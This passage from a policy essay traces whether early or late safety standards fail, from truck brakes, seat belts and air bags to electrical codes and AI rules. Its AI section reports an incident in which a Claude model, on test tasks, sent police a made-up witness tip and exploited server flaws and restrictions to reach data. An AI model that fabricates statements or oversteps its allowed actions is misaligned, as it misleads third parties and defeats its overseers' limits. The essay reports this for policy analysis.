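NHTSA also misjudged equipment in the 1970s. Its Standard 121 set stopping distances for trucks with air brakes. The Ninth Circuit recounted the rule's history in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978). In 1970 the agency proposed that a truck should stop from 60 miles per hour within 217 feet on a dry road, without leaving its lane or locking a wheel for more than a moment. This requires an average deceleration of 0.55 g (v²/2d). NHTSA relaxed the distance four times, reaching 293 feet, or 0.41 g, by 1976.

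This performance standard did not require a specific device, but trucks needed much stronger front brakes to meet it, and manufacturers added antilock systems to keep the wheels from locking. A small computer on each axle sensed when a wheel was about to lock and briefly released the brake. If the antilock failed, the stronger brakes could lock the front wheels and make the truck swerve or jackknife.

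The antilock systems failed often. Consolidated Freightways, a trucking company, found that 65% of the devices on its trailers had malfunctioned, and a later check found faults on 48% of trailers. General Motors found 59% out of order among its customers' vehicles. These checks covered few vehicles, but other evidence also suggested that the systems were unreliable. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning, and Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses as soon as they arrived.

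The court agreed that trucks needed better brakes, but held that NHTSA's standard was "neither reasonable nor practicable" when it took effect. NHTSA had answered the complaints partly by testing three tractor-trailers. The judges struck down the stopping distances from 60 miles per hour until the agency had better evidence that the equipment was reliable on the road. One truck owner later asked, through his senator, whether the government would repay him for the faulty system, according to a letter from NHTSA. The agency did not require antilock brakes on heavy vehicles again until March 1995 (Federal Register, 1995).

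Standard 121 came late for trucks, which had been on American roads for more than sixty years, but early for truck antilock systems, which manufacturers had barely begun to mass-produce. The age of the vehicle was no guide to whether its newest part would work. Trials on a few hundred working trucks would probably have exposed the problem, because the faults appeared with use and not in the factory.

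### Automatic belts and the State Farm decision

After the interlock, NHTSA returned to passive restraints. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in air bags or automatic belts, starting with 1982 models. An automatic belt moves into place around the occupant when the door closes or the car starts. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection two to one over rules that forced them to buckle up.

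The department had expected air bags in most of these cars, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all of them. Most of the belts would be easy to detach. Under a new administration that wanted less regulation, NHTSA rescinded the rule in October 1981, arguing that many people would detach the belts and that the benefits might not justify the cost.

The insurer State Farm challenged the decision and won in the Supreme Court in 1983. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring air bags alone before it dropped the whole rule. Five also rejected its reasoning about belts. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but a detachable automatic belt keeps working until someone disconnects it, so people who did nothing would stay protected. The case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, established that an agency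 needs sound reasons to withdraw a rule as well as to issue one.

The Court also read the 1966 vehicle safety act as allowing standards that push manufacturers beyond current technology. This is compatible with the truck brake decision. NHTSA could demand equipment that was not yet common, but it had to show that the equipment would work.

In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, issued a rule requiring automatic protection in some 1987 models and in all cars by the 1990 model year, unless states with two thirds of the population had passed suitable belt laws by April 1989. In response, carmakers set up a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, to campaign for belt laws. These laws covered 93% of the population by 1992, but the states had not met the rule's conditions by the deadline, so carmakers still had to install automatic protection.

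Automatic belts did not last long. In the most popular type, a motor pulled the shoulder belt along a track above the door, but people still had to fasten the lap belt themselves and often forgot. Without it, they could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. General Motors attached a combined lap and shoulder belt to the door, but most people unbuckled it to get out, as they would an ordinary belt. Surveys generally found that automatic belts increased belt use, but carmakers soon switched to air bags with ordinary belts, and Congress later required air bags.

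### Laws that required people to buckle up

The Australian state of Victoria passed the first law requiring people to wear seat belts in 1970. The other Australian states followed, and belt use across the country rose from just over 20% to about 75%. Persuasion achieved much less. The best documented result from publicity was in Sweden, where a three-year campaign that also offered incentives brought belt use to 36% in 1974. In southeast Michigan, nearly $1 million of advertising in the late 1970s raised belt use by four or five percentage points.

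American politicians were slow to copy Australia. Congress offered states money in 1973 to pass belt laws but withdrew the offer in 1974, the year it banned the interlock. New York passed the first state law for adults in 1984, and another 30 states had followed by 1987. Belt use rose by more than 30 percentage points on average in states with new laws, though it often fell slightly within a year.

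Most of these laws were a compromise. Under a *primary* law, police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Under a *secondary* law, they can write a ticket for it only after stopping the driver for something else, such as speeding. No other country had secondary laws, according to the Transportation Research Board. In 2002, belt use was 80% in places with primary laws and 69% in the other states.

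States that chose primary laws may have had drivers who were already more willing to wear belts, so changes within the same state are better evidence. In states that moved from a secondary to a primary law in the 1990s, belt use rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Enforcement also raised belt use. In Elmira, New York, it rose from 49% to 77% after a well-publicised police campaign.

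By May 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had primary laws, which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a seat belt. Another 14 states had secondary laws, which police can enforce only after stopping a driver for something else, and New Hampshire had no law for adults. Many people now buckle up even where police can't stop them for not doing so. Seat belt use was 91.9% in states with primary laws and 88.7% elsewhere, a gap that had narrowed to within the survey's margin of error.

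Those who still don't are a dangerous minority, mostly to themselves. In 2024, 8.8% of front-seat occupants were unbelted in the daytime, but they made up 39.7% of the front-seat occupants killed in the daytime. An unbelted person was therefore about seven times as likely to die as a belted one:

(39.7/8.8) ÷ (60.3/91.2) = 6.8.

Belts can account for only part of that difference. NHTSA estimates that they reduce a front-seat occupant's risk of death in a car by 45%, so an unbelted person would be about 1.8 times (1/0.55) as likely to die in the same crash. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from driving behavior, since people who don't wear belts are also more likely to speed and drink. Simply comparing belted and unbelted people therefore greatly exaggerates the effect of a belt.

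### Air bags and the people missing from the test

The automatic protection rule required air bags to be tested with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, in a car that hit a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour. Testing without a belt was reasonable in 1984, when 14% of drivers wore one, but it required a powerful bag. If the car decelerates at 15 g (484 feet per second squared), an unbelted driver moves a foot towards the wheel in √(2 × 1/484), or about 0.06 seconds, and the bag has to fill before then.

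An air bag that opens this fast can kill someone already against it. Hard braking before a crash could throw an unbelted child onto the dashboard, and a rear-facing infant seat placed the baby's head right beside the bag. Short drivers, many of them women, were also at risk because they sat close to the wheel. Federal investigators attributed roughly 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to air bags. Most of those killed were children, and many of the 290 would otherwise have escaped serious injury.

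The airbag deaths became a national scandal in 1996. By then 61% of Americans wore belts, but the test was still based on unbelted riders. It also left out the small people whom a strong airbag endangered. Officials could have included them in 1984 without predicting anything, because children already rode in front seats.

In 1997 NHTSA let manufacturers replace the barrier crash test for unbelted dummies with a gentler sled test, which allowed less forceful air bags. A rule issued in 2000 added tests with dummies the size of small women and children and lowered the top speed of the unbelted barrier test to 25 miles per hour. Manufacturers could pass by using sensors that switch the air bag off for a child or make it open more gently. The new requirements applied to all new cars by the 2007 model year. Safety campaigns also told parents to put children in the back seat, which helped in cars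 with the older air bags.

### Whether drivers cancel out safety gains

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules might save no lives because drivers who feel safer take more risks. Economists call this *offsetting behaviour*. Peltzman fitted an equation to American traffic death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol and the share of young drivers. He then used it to predict deaths after the 1966 act and compared the prediction with actual deaths.

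Peltzman found no overall benefit. His results suggested that crashes had become less deadly for people in cars but more frequent, and that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car cancelled the gain. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected the model and its assumptions. The later study that credited federal standards with about 37,000 fewer deaths in 1975–78 also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions between regulated cars and pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

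Other economists redid the statistical analysis. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting but wrote that the effects of the safety devices "appear to swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

The question is not quite settled. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* notes that most tests found some offsetting, but they used national or state totals, which can hide differences between drivers. Its analysis of individual drivers found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, as Peltzman would expect. This is weaker evidence about deaths, which air bags mainly prevent, because deaths are too rare to study well in a sample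 of drivers.

If a seat belt cuts a driver's risk of dying in a crash by 45%, the driver would have to have 82% more potentially fatal crashes to lose the whole benefit. That would take a very large change in behaviour. Peltzman's data also came too early to show much. The federal government later estimated that safety equipment prevented about 5% of potential deaths in cars and light trucks in 1972, an effect that is easy to miss among the normal yearly variation in deaths.

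Peltzman has since called the paper "a primitive piece of work". In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he still defends the theory but says he never advised anyone against wearing a belt.

### Estimating the lives saved

The estimate for 1972 comes from Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. Kahane calculated that these technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, including 329,715 saved by seat belts, 79,989 by energy-absorbing steering columns and 42,856 by frontal air bags.

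Kahane starts with the number of people who died and works backwards, removing one device at a time. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. NHTSA's studies found that air bags cut deaths in such crashes by 25.3%, so without them there would have been 381/0.747, or 510 deaths. Belts cut deaths by 42%, so without belts there would have been 510/0.58, or 879. Steering columns cut deaths by 12.1%, so without them there would have been 879/0.879, or 1,000. Together, the three devices saved 619 people.

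Nobody can identify those 619 people, and Kahane admits that believing in them is "a leap of faith". The method also assumes that Americans would have driven just as far and in the same way without the equipment. Because this assumption excludes offsetting behaviour, the estimate cannot be used to refute Peltzman. Kahane adds that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, which would have saved some of the same lives.

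The estimated number of lives saved each year depends heavily on belt use. It rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mainly because new laws required people to wear the belts that most cars already had.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer, higher estimate that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. The accompanying cost study, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), estimates that the equipment and the extra fuel to carry it cost $1.05 trillion in 2019 dollars. It estimates that the standards saved $3.7 trillion in medical care, lost work, property damage and similar costs, before counting any value for life itself.

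Simons and colleagues attribute 61% of those savings to federal requirements and 39% to equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily. This division is uncertain because manufacturers may install equipment early when they expect a rule, and some would eventually have installed the required equipment without one.

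## Whether early rules fail more often: theories since 1980 and a test on these cases

The National Electrical Code came out when about 2% of American homes had electricity, and electricians still follow it. The ignition interlock requirement came half a century after mass adoption of the car, and Congress ended it in little more than a year. These cases don't fit the idea that early standards fail and late ones succeed, but it is easy to pick two cases that suit an argument. For a fairer test, this section reviews the reasons for expecting early rules to fail and then examines more cases.

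### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known reason in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

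Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later people knew about these problems, but by then too many other things depended on the car as it was to change it easily. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

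Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. According to Genus and Stirling, he also wanted them to keep several options open and avoid high fixed costs. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations, because a mistake in one takes years to correct. People often treat the dilemma as a reason to act early or a reason to wait, but Collingridge drew neither conclusion.

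He also distrusted experts. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and an official limit on safe exposure based on his findings turned out to be wrong. Any standard that sets a number is less reliable when other people have little chance of checking that number.

Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. He also thinks Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of petrol cars.

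The first objection applies well to machines but less well to rules, because making a rule easy to revise mostly takes a standing committee, whose cost is known. The second objection fits the history, since Parliament could have avoided the main faults of both the Locomotive Act and the Electric Lighting Act without foreseeing how either technology would develop.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that Collingridge's dilemma rests on separate assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption that control is easy at the start is doubtful. New York State ordered its electric companies to bury their wires in 1884, when the industry was very young, but they mostly ignored the law for five years.

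Collingridge's argument implies that early rules will often be wrong, that late rules will be better informed but expensive to apply, and that easily corrected rules will work best whenever they are adopted.

### Dominant designs and narrow windows

In the 1970s, the innovation scholars James Utterback and William Abernathy studied timing from the manufacturer's side. A new product usually starts with many competing designs, as when steam, electric and petrol cars shared the roads around 1900. Makers and buyers then settle on one, which Utterback and Abernathy called the *dominant design*, and companies focus on making it more cheaply.

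They were not writing about safety rules, but their theory clearly implies that a design standard written before the dominant design appears favors one competing design that may not win, while one written afterwards mostly records what manufacturers already do. Timing should matter much less for a performance standard.

The economic historian Paul David studied standards that make products compatible, where each user gains when others choose the same system. In such markets a small early lead can grow until rivals are locked out, as in David's famous example of the QWERTY keyboard. In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, he warned that a premature standard closes off investment in alternatives, but also that postponing an official standard slows adoption and does not prevent an unofficial, possibly poor one from forming.

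In a 1987 essay, he described the result as a narrow window for policy. He compared governments to blind giants because they have the most influence at the start, when they know the least. By the time they know more, the market has already committed to a standard. *Standards battles and public policy*, by Cabral and Kretschmer, quotes his advice that governments could try to delay that commitment.

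They contribute a mathematical model of the choice. Two systems compete, and one new user arrives in each period. Each user gets a value of 1 from the system they prefer or 0 from the other, plus *w* for each person already using the system they choose. Once one system leads by more than 1/*w* users, even people who prefer the other will join the leader, so the other gains no more users. If *w* is 0.1, this takes a lead of more than ten users.

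The government in the model knows that one system suits more people but not which one. If it cares only about the present, it should back the leader at once. If it cares only about the distant future, it should wait until the leader is about to lock in, then support the laggard just enough to cut the lead from ten users to five. For governments between these extremes, Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that it may be best not to intervene.

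This model assumes that a government loses nothing by waiting. That is reasonable for a contest between two kinds of video recorder, but not for a safety rule, because people get hurt in the meantime. Many safety rules also have little to do with compatibility. If one household installs thick wire, its neighbours don't need to do the same. David's window therefore applies better to fuses, plugs, headlights and road signs than to wire sizes or brakes.

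Lock-in can also happen without an official standard. In the late 1950s, about a dozen types of nuclear reactor were under consideration. The US Navy chose the light-water type for its submarines, and the civilian industry ended up with it too, although one economist who studied the episode reported that it was considered inferior.

David also pointed out that engineers discover many of a product's faults only when people use it. Advocates of waiting tend to forget that the knowledge that improves a later rule therefore comes from use, not from the passage of time, and that if the faults are dangerous, some users will be injured before the rule is written.

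### Clark's elephants

David Clark, a network engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is credited with a theory about the best time to set a technical standard, known mainly from a popular networking textbook by Andrew Tanenbaum. According to the theory, activity around a new technology has two humps, likened to elephants. The first is research, and the second, much larger, is commercial investment. Standards should be set in the dip between them. A standard set earlier will be bad because the research is unfinished, and companies will ignore one set later because they have already invested in different systems.

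Clark used elephants differently in *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (1992), his slides for a meeting of the engineers who write the Internet's standards. There they stand for large forces and dangers, some still far off. He wrote that the difficulty is "assigning the correct degree of fear to distant elephants", and he wondered when the engineers should have declared panic about security. His advice was always to ask what would happen if one did nothing. For safety rules, this question is more useful than the two humps because answering it means considering the consequences of waiting.

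The standard example of bad timing is OSI, a set of rules for communication between computers. An international committee drew it up, and most governments and large manufacturers supported it, but it lost to TCP/IP, the rules the Internet uses. According to the textbook, OSI came too late, when universities were already using TCP/IP, though people now cite it as a warning against standardising too soon.

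OSI failed even though demand was clear. Gaynor and Bradner (2001), in *The Real Options Approach to Standardization*, note that customers wanted different makes of computer to work together. Demand for email was clear too, but the official standard that experts expected to win, X.400, lost to the Internet's simpler scheme. A stable use pattern did not prevent people from writing the wrong standard. TCP/IP had the advantage that engineers had derived it from a working network, whereas the OSI framework came first and working systems were supposed to follow.

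### A worked example of acting now or waiting

In all of these theories, waiting brings knowledge but also has drawbacks, so whether to wait depends on how large each is. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a new product has 1 million users this year, 2 million next year and 4 million the year after. Each year, it causes 20 injuries per million users that a good rule would prevent. Over three years, that makes 20 + 40 + 80 = 140 injuries. Officials can write a rule now, with a 50% chance of getting it wrong, or wait three years and have a 20% chance of getting it wrong. A wrong rule prevents no injuries.

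Acting now prevents 0.5 × 140 = 70 injuries on average, but it raises the chance of a wrong rule by 0.3. Let *C* be the full cost of a wrong rule, converted into injuries. It includes the expense to makers and users, the benefits people lose, and the later injuries that a correct rule would have prevented. Acting now is better if

70 > 0.3*C*, or *C* < 70/0.3 ≈ 233.

A rule that is as likely to be wrong as right can therefore be worth writing if its failure would do less harm than about 233 injuries.

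Much of that harm depends on how long the wrong rule stays in force. Suppose it does harm equivalent to 60 injuries each year. The expected loss is 70 + 0.5*C* for acting now and 140 + 0.2*C* for waiting.

| Years to correct a wrong rule | Cost of a wrong rule (*C*) | Expected loss, acting now | Expected loss, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 130 | 164 |
| 3 | 180 | 160 | 176 |
| 5 | 300 | 220 | 200 |
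| 11 | 660 | 400 | 272 |

The break-even point is just under four years. The American electrical code is now revised every three years, which would favour acting. Parliament took eleven years after Benz's first car to free light vehicles from the Locomotive Acts, which would favour waiting, even though the early rule is equally likely to be wrong in both cases.

Other assumptions matter as much. If three years of experience reduced the chance of error only from 50% to 40%, the break-even cost would rise from 233 to 700. If the early rule had an 80% chance of being wrong and the later one still had a 20% chance, the break-even cost would fall to 47. Critics of early rules implicitly claim that officials learn a great deal by waiting, which is only sometimes true.

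Products already in use strengthen the case for acting now. If the later rule exempts these products and people keep them for another five years on average, the 4 million people using them in the third year would suffer 4 × 20 × 5 = 400 more injuries, whether or not the later rule was right. Acting now has an even chance of preventing those injuries. If *C* leaves them out, the expected benefit of acting rises from 70 to 270, and the break-even cost from 233 to 900.

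One omitted effect works in the other direction. A bad early rule can discourage people from using the product at all, so they never gain the experience or make the complaints that would get the rule corrected. The Locomotive Acts probably had this effect on motoring.

### Why small revisions are worth more than large ones

Gaynor and Bradner compare a standard to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. The holder can lose no more than the option's price but can gain a great deal, so options are worth more when the future is uncertain. Gaynor and Bradner argue that the writers of a standard should likewise start with something simple, let people try it, and keep the right to extend or drop it.

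They also recommend dividing a standard into parts that its writers can replace separately. Suppose a proposed revision changes *j* parts, and each change makes the standard better or worse by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the committee must accept or reject the whole package, it accepts only packages that are better overall, and its average gain is about 0.4σ√*j*. If it can judge each part separately, it keeps only the improvements, and its average gain is about 0.4σ*j*. Separate revision therefore gains √*j* times as much, or three times as much with nine parts.

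This calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that dividing the standard has no drawbacks. Wiring rules often depend on one another (the right fuse depends on the thickness of the wire), so the real advantage is smaller. But it is still a good reason to prefer the electrical code's separate chapters to an Act of Parliament, which people had to attack or defend more or less whole. The Bureau of Standards did something similar in 1916 when it issued its safety code for trial use only.

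### Twelve rules compared

The table applies the theories to twelve rules from the earlier history. "After mass adoption" refers to the adoption of electricity or motor vehicles in general, so a device that was new at the time is mentioned separately.

| Rule | Adoption at the time | Stable use pattern? | Type | How to revise it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Locomotive Act, 1865 | No petrol cars | No | Conduct | Act of Parliament | Failed for cars; replaced in 1896 |
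| Purchase clause, Electric Lighting Act, 1882 | A few British towns | No | Economic | Act of Parliament | Failed; amended in 1888 |
| British engineers' wiring rules, 1882 | A few British towns | No | Mixed | New edition | Lasted, after decades of competition from rival rules |
| National Electrical Code, 1897 | About 2% of US homes | No | Mixed | New edition | Lasted |
| Low speed limits in US cities, 1901–06 | Under 5 vehicles per 1,000 people | No | Conduct | Mostly state law | Failed; widely evaded |
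| New York City driving rules, 1903 | Under 1 vehicle per 1,000 people | No | Conduct | City rules | Lasted in outline |
| Sealed-beam headlights, 1940 | After mass adoption | Yes | Design | State laws, later a federal rule | Helped at first, then failed by freezing the design |
| Ground-fault interrupters, 1968 | After mass adoption; new device | Yes | Design | New edition | Succeeded |
| Belts in new US cars, 1968 | After mass adoption | Yes | Mostly design | Agency order | Succeeded once people had to wear them |
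| Ignition interlock, 1973 | After mass adoption; new device | Yes | Design | Agency order | Failed; evaded and banned |
| Truck air-brake standard, 1970s | After mass adoption; new antilock parts | Yes | Performance | Agency order | Failed; partly struck down |
| Automatic protection rule, 1984 | After mass adoption; air bags rare | Yes | Performance | Agency order | Succeeded overall, but its test led to dangerous air bags |

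Three of the six early rules failed, and so did three of the six late ones. Every early rule in the table came before uses had settled and every late one came after, so the column on use patterns gives the same split. These cases don't support the claim that standards fail when they come before stable use.

Whether a rule was a design or a performance standard does not separate the successes from the failures well either. The truck brake standard was a performance standard and failed, while the belt requirement mostly prescribed equipment and saved more lives than anything else in the table. Design standards did cause the most obvious case of lock-in, the sealed-beam headlight. That case is a problem for the simplest reading of Utterback and Abernathy's theory, because the lamp was a mature, widely used design and better ones were still developed later.

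The revision column best matches which rules failed. All four rules that could be changed only by new legislation failed. Of the eight that a committee, city or agency could change, two failed, and both were gone or greatly weakened within a few years. If the six failures had been spread at random among the twelve rules, they would have included all four that needed legislation only about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the strength of the pattern, because the revision column was picked as the best of several.

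The result is also partly circular, because amending an Act counts as evidence that it failed, while a new edition of a code counts as normal maintenance. The electrical code contained bad clauses, such as the insurers' requirement for expensive insulated tubes, and would have many failures if each clause were counted as a separate rule. Easy revision seems to have made mistakes less harmful, which is what matters in the worked example, but there is no evidence that it made them less common.

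A committee that can revise a rule at any time may still leave a mistake in place. The electrical code's exception on grounding electric ranges lasted almost fifty years, far longer than the interlock. The interlock annoyed millions of drivers every morning, while the exception endangered only the few people whose range had a broken wire. Collingridge's first condition for a correctable decision was that people discover the mistake quickly, which is harder when the mistake affects few people.

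### What the late failures had in common

Regulators had studied the hazards before they required the interlock and the new truck brakes, but they had hardly tried either remedy in ordinary use. The air bag test was similarly flawed because it left out small people.

The computing magazine ACM Queue makes a similar distinction among software standards. It argues that some, including the one for the database language SQL, had no proper test of whether different companies' products worked together, and so became "meaningless check-box requirements". Products that follow the Internet's protocols are useless unless they work with one another, so every use tests whether they do.

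A column for realistic trials might separate the late rules that held up from those that failed better than any column now in the table. It would work less well for the early rules. The British engineers wrote their wiring rules in under six weeks without trials, yet the rules held up because the engineers already understood how a current heats a wire. In both periods, rules did better when their writers understood the specific thing they were regulating, and how widely the technology had spread was a poor guide to whether they did.

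Clark's dip between research and investment has some support. The electrical code first required ground-fault interrupters after the main research on electric shock but before manufacturers had sold the devices widely. With seat belts, the dip passed without an agreed standard. Companies rushed into the market, and many of their belts failed in tests. Electric lighting had no dip, because in 1882 British investors were already investing heavily in the industry while engineers were still working out how to supply a town.

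### How much twelve cases can prove

If early rules failed 60% of the time and late rules 30%, a sample of six early and six late rules would still show no difference, or more failures among the late rules, about one time in five. So the tie in the table cannot rule out a large effect of timing.

Changing a few disputed classifications would also break the tie. Much of the British electrical trade preferred other rules to the engineers' for decades, and counting this as wide evasion would raise the early failures to four out of six. Counting the air bag rule as a failure because of the people air bags killed would raise the late failures to four out of six. The Electric Lighting Act's purchase clause was an economic term, not a safety rule, and excluding it would lower the early failures to two out of five.

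A rule's survival also doesn't show that it succeeded. Researchers have estimated how many lives seat belts and air bags save, but nobody has shown that any of the early rules in the table reduced harm. They may well have done so, and the physics suggests that the wiring rules did.

Early rules probably look even more successful than they really were because failures are forgotten. Organisations whose rules lasted publish anniversary histories, while an ordinance that a town passed in 1890 and dropped in 1892 may survive only in council minutes. Some bias runs the other way, because people enjoy retelling absurd old laws. The red flag rule is far better known than the engineers' limit on wire temperature. The record of late rules is also incomplete, because it omits standards that nobody wrote. For example, the table does not include the abandoned belt standard of the 1950s.

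The pattern in the revision column might have another cause. Only one of the four electrical rules failed, compared with five of the eight for road vehicles. Electrical rules mostly cover how trained people install equipment, and households don't have to do anything. Speed limits and interlocks require millions of people to change a habit. Rules that require this may fail more often, no matter who writes them or how easy they are to revise.

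To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to list every standard that selected bodies issued in selected years, including the forgotten ones, and trace what happened to each without knowing the outcome in advance. The choice of cases would then not depend on which rules became famous.

### A comparison from mobile telephones

Mobile phones offer a cleaner comparison of timing, because two rich regions treated the same technology differently. Cabral and Kretschmer recount that European authorities imposed a common standard for second-generation mobile networks very early, while the American regulator let companies compete with different standards. Mobile phones at first spread faster in Europe, at roughly similar prices, and Europeans could more easily use them when travelling.

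Americans later caught up in both respects, and both competing third-generation standards used CDMA, a technology that had emerged from the American contest. Europe got the benefits of a common system sooner, while the United States learned more about which technology was better. This is roughly the trade-off that David described.

The European standard came early, but this evidence gives little reason to call it a failure. However, Europe and the United States differed in many other ways, and a phone that loses its signal at the border is a much smaller problem than a brake that locks. The American regulator could wait because the delay left phone customers with worse coverage rather than at risk of injury.

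## AI safety rules and the spread of AI use, 2022–2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2026 more than a billion people, roughly one in eight worldwide, were using AI, and about half of American adults were using chatbots. Electricity took about fifteen years to spread from a tenth of American homes to half. Chatbot use rose from a tenth of American adults to half in about three years, so most AI rules date from the middle of this spread, when use was growing fastest.

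### Surveys of people, workers and employers

The Pew Research Center has asked American adults about ChatGPT every year since 2023. Gallup asks workers whether they use any kind of AI in their jobs a few times a year or more.

| Year | Adults who have used ChatGPT | Workers who use AI in their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 21% |
| 2024 | 23% | not given |
| 2025 | 34% | nearly half |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% |

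The figures for adults come from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Gallup's figures for 2023 and 2025, and Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* gives the figure for the second quarter of 2026.

The logistic method used earlier for electricity fits the ChatGPT series well. The odds rose from 0.22 (18%) to 0.79 (44%) in three years, or about 53% a year, compared with 15% a year for electricity. A line through those two points gives 25% for 2024 and 34% for 2025, close to what Pew found. But the line crosses 10% before ChatGPT existed. People took up ChatGPT much faster in its first months than a logistic curve allows, probably because anyone with a browser could try it free, whereas every new electricity customer needed wiring.

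Extending the line forwards is risky too. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of adults never use a chatbot. Of these, 21% thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If they all did, the share of adults using chatbots would rise by about ten percentage points. But 40% of the non-users, or a fifth of all adults, said they were not at all likely to start. They may turn out like the farm homes that the electricity curve did not account for.

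The measured level of use also depends on what a survey counts. Gallup found that half of employees used AI at work in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, while Gottfried and colleagues found that only 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work tasks that month. Pew changed its question in 2026 to ask about several chatbots at once, so part of that year's rise may come from the wording. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, so many people who never open a chatbot still use AI.

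The earlier cut-offs for early and late rules were shares of households. If half of adults use a chatbot, and one adult's use is independent of the other's, at least one person uses a chatbot in 75% of two-adult homes. The real figure is lower because people who live together tend to have similar habits, but households must still have reached 50% before adults did.

Figures for employers are less direct. Kemp reports that 47% of employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had adopted AI tools, up from 41% a quarter earlier, while one in five did not know. Because this is a share of employees, companies with more staff count for more, and the share of firms that have adopted AI tools could be quite different.

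### From answering questions to taking actions

The share of people who use AI is a poor measure of what they do with it. Many people now use AI *agents*, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps by clicking through websites, filling in forms or running software. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe in 2023 and lets an agent do the shopping in 2026 counts as one user in both years. Counts of electrified homes similarly left out the new appliances people began using in them.

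Most use is still fairly simple. According to Kemp, workers most often use AI for writing, research and solving problems. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16% of employees used AI daily in August 2026, up from 12% the previous autumn. None of these surveys measures how many people let AI act for them, the figure rule-writers would most like to have.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report at length. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching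 the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from using forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

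In the report's more deliberate cases, Claude exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data that was for sale. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

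The false tip did little damage, and because it happened in a company's own test, it does not show how often customers' agents do such things. It does show a new kind of hazard. A chatbot that invents a witness statement misleads the person who asked for it, but an agent can send the statement to a police department that never chose to use AI. Counting chatbot users therefore leaves out others exposed to the hazard, just as counting car owners in 1915 left out pedestrians.

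Anthropic's instructions to the model also covered only the harmful actions that somebody had thought of, as lists usually do, and using an ordinary web form was not among them. By the definition used for electricity and cars, the use pattern for AI was clearly not stable in late 2026.

### The main rules and their dates

The table lists seven rules alongside Pew's figures for ChatGPT. The figures are American, so they are only a rough guide for the European and international rules.

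| Rule | Date | Adults who had used ChatGPT | Binding in December 2026? | Test method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Under 18% | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | About 20% | No | Audit of procedures |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | 23–34% | Partly | Standards late |
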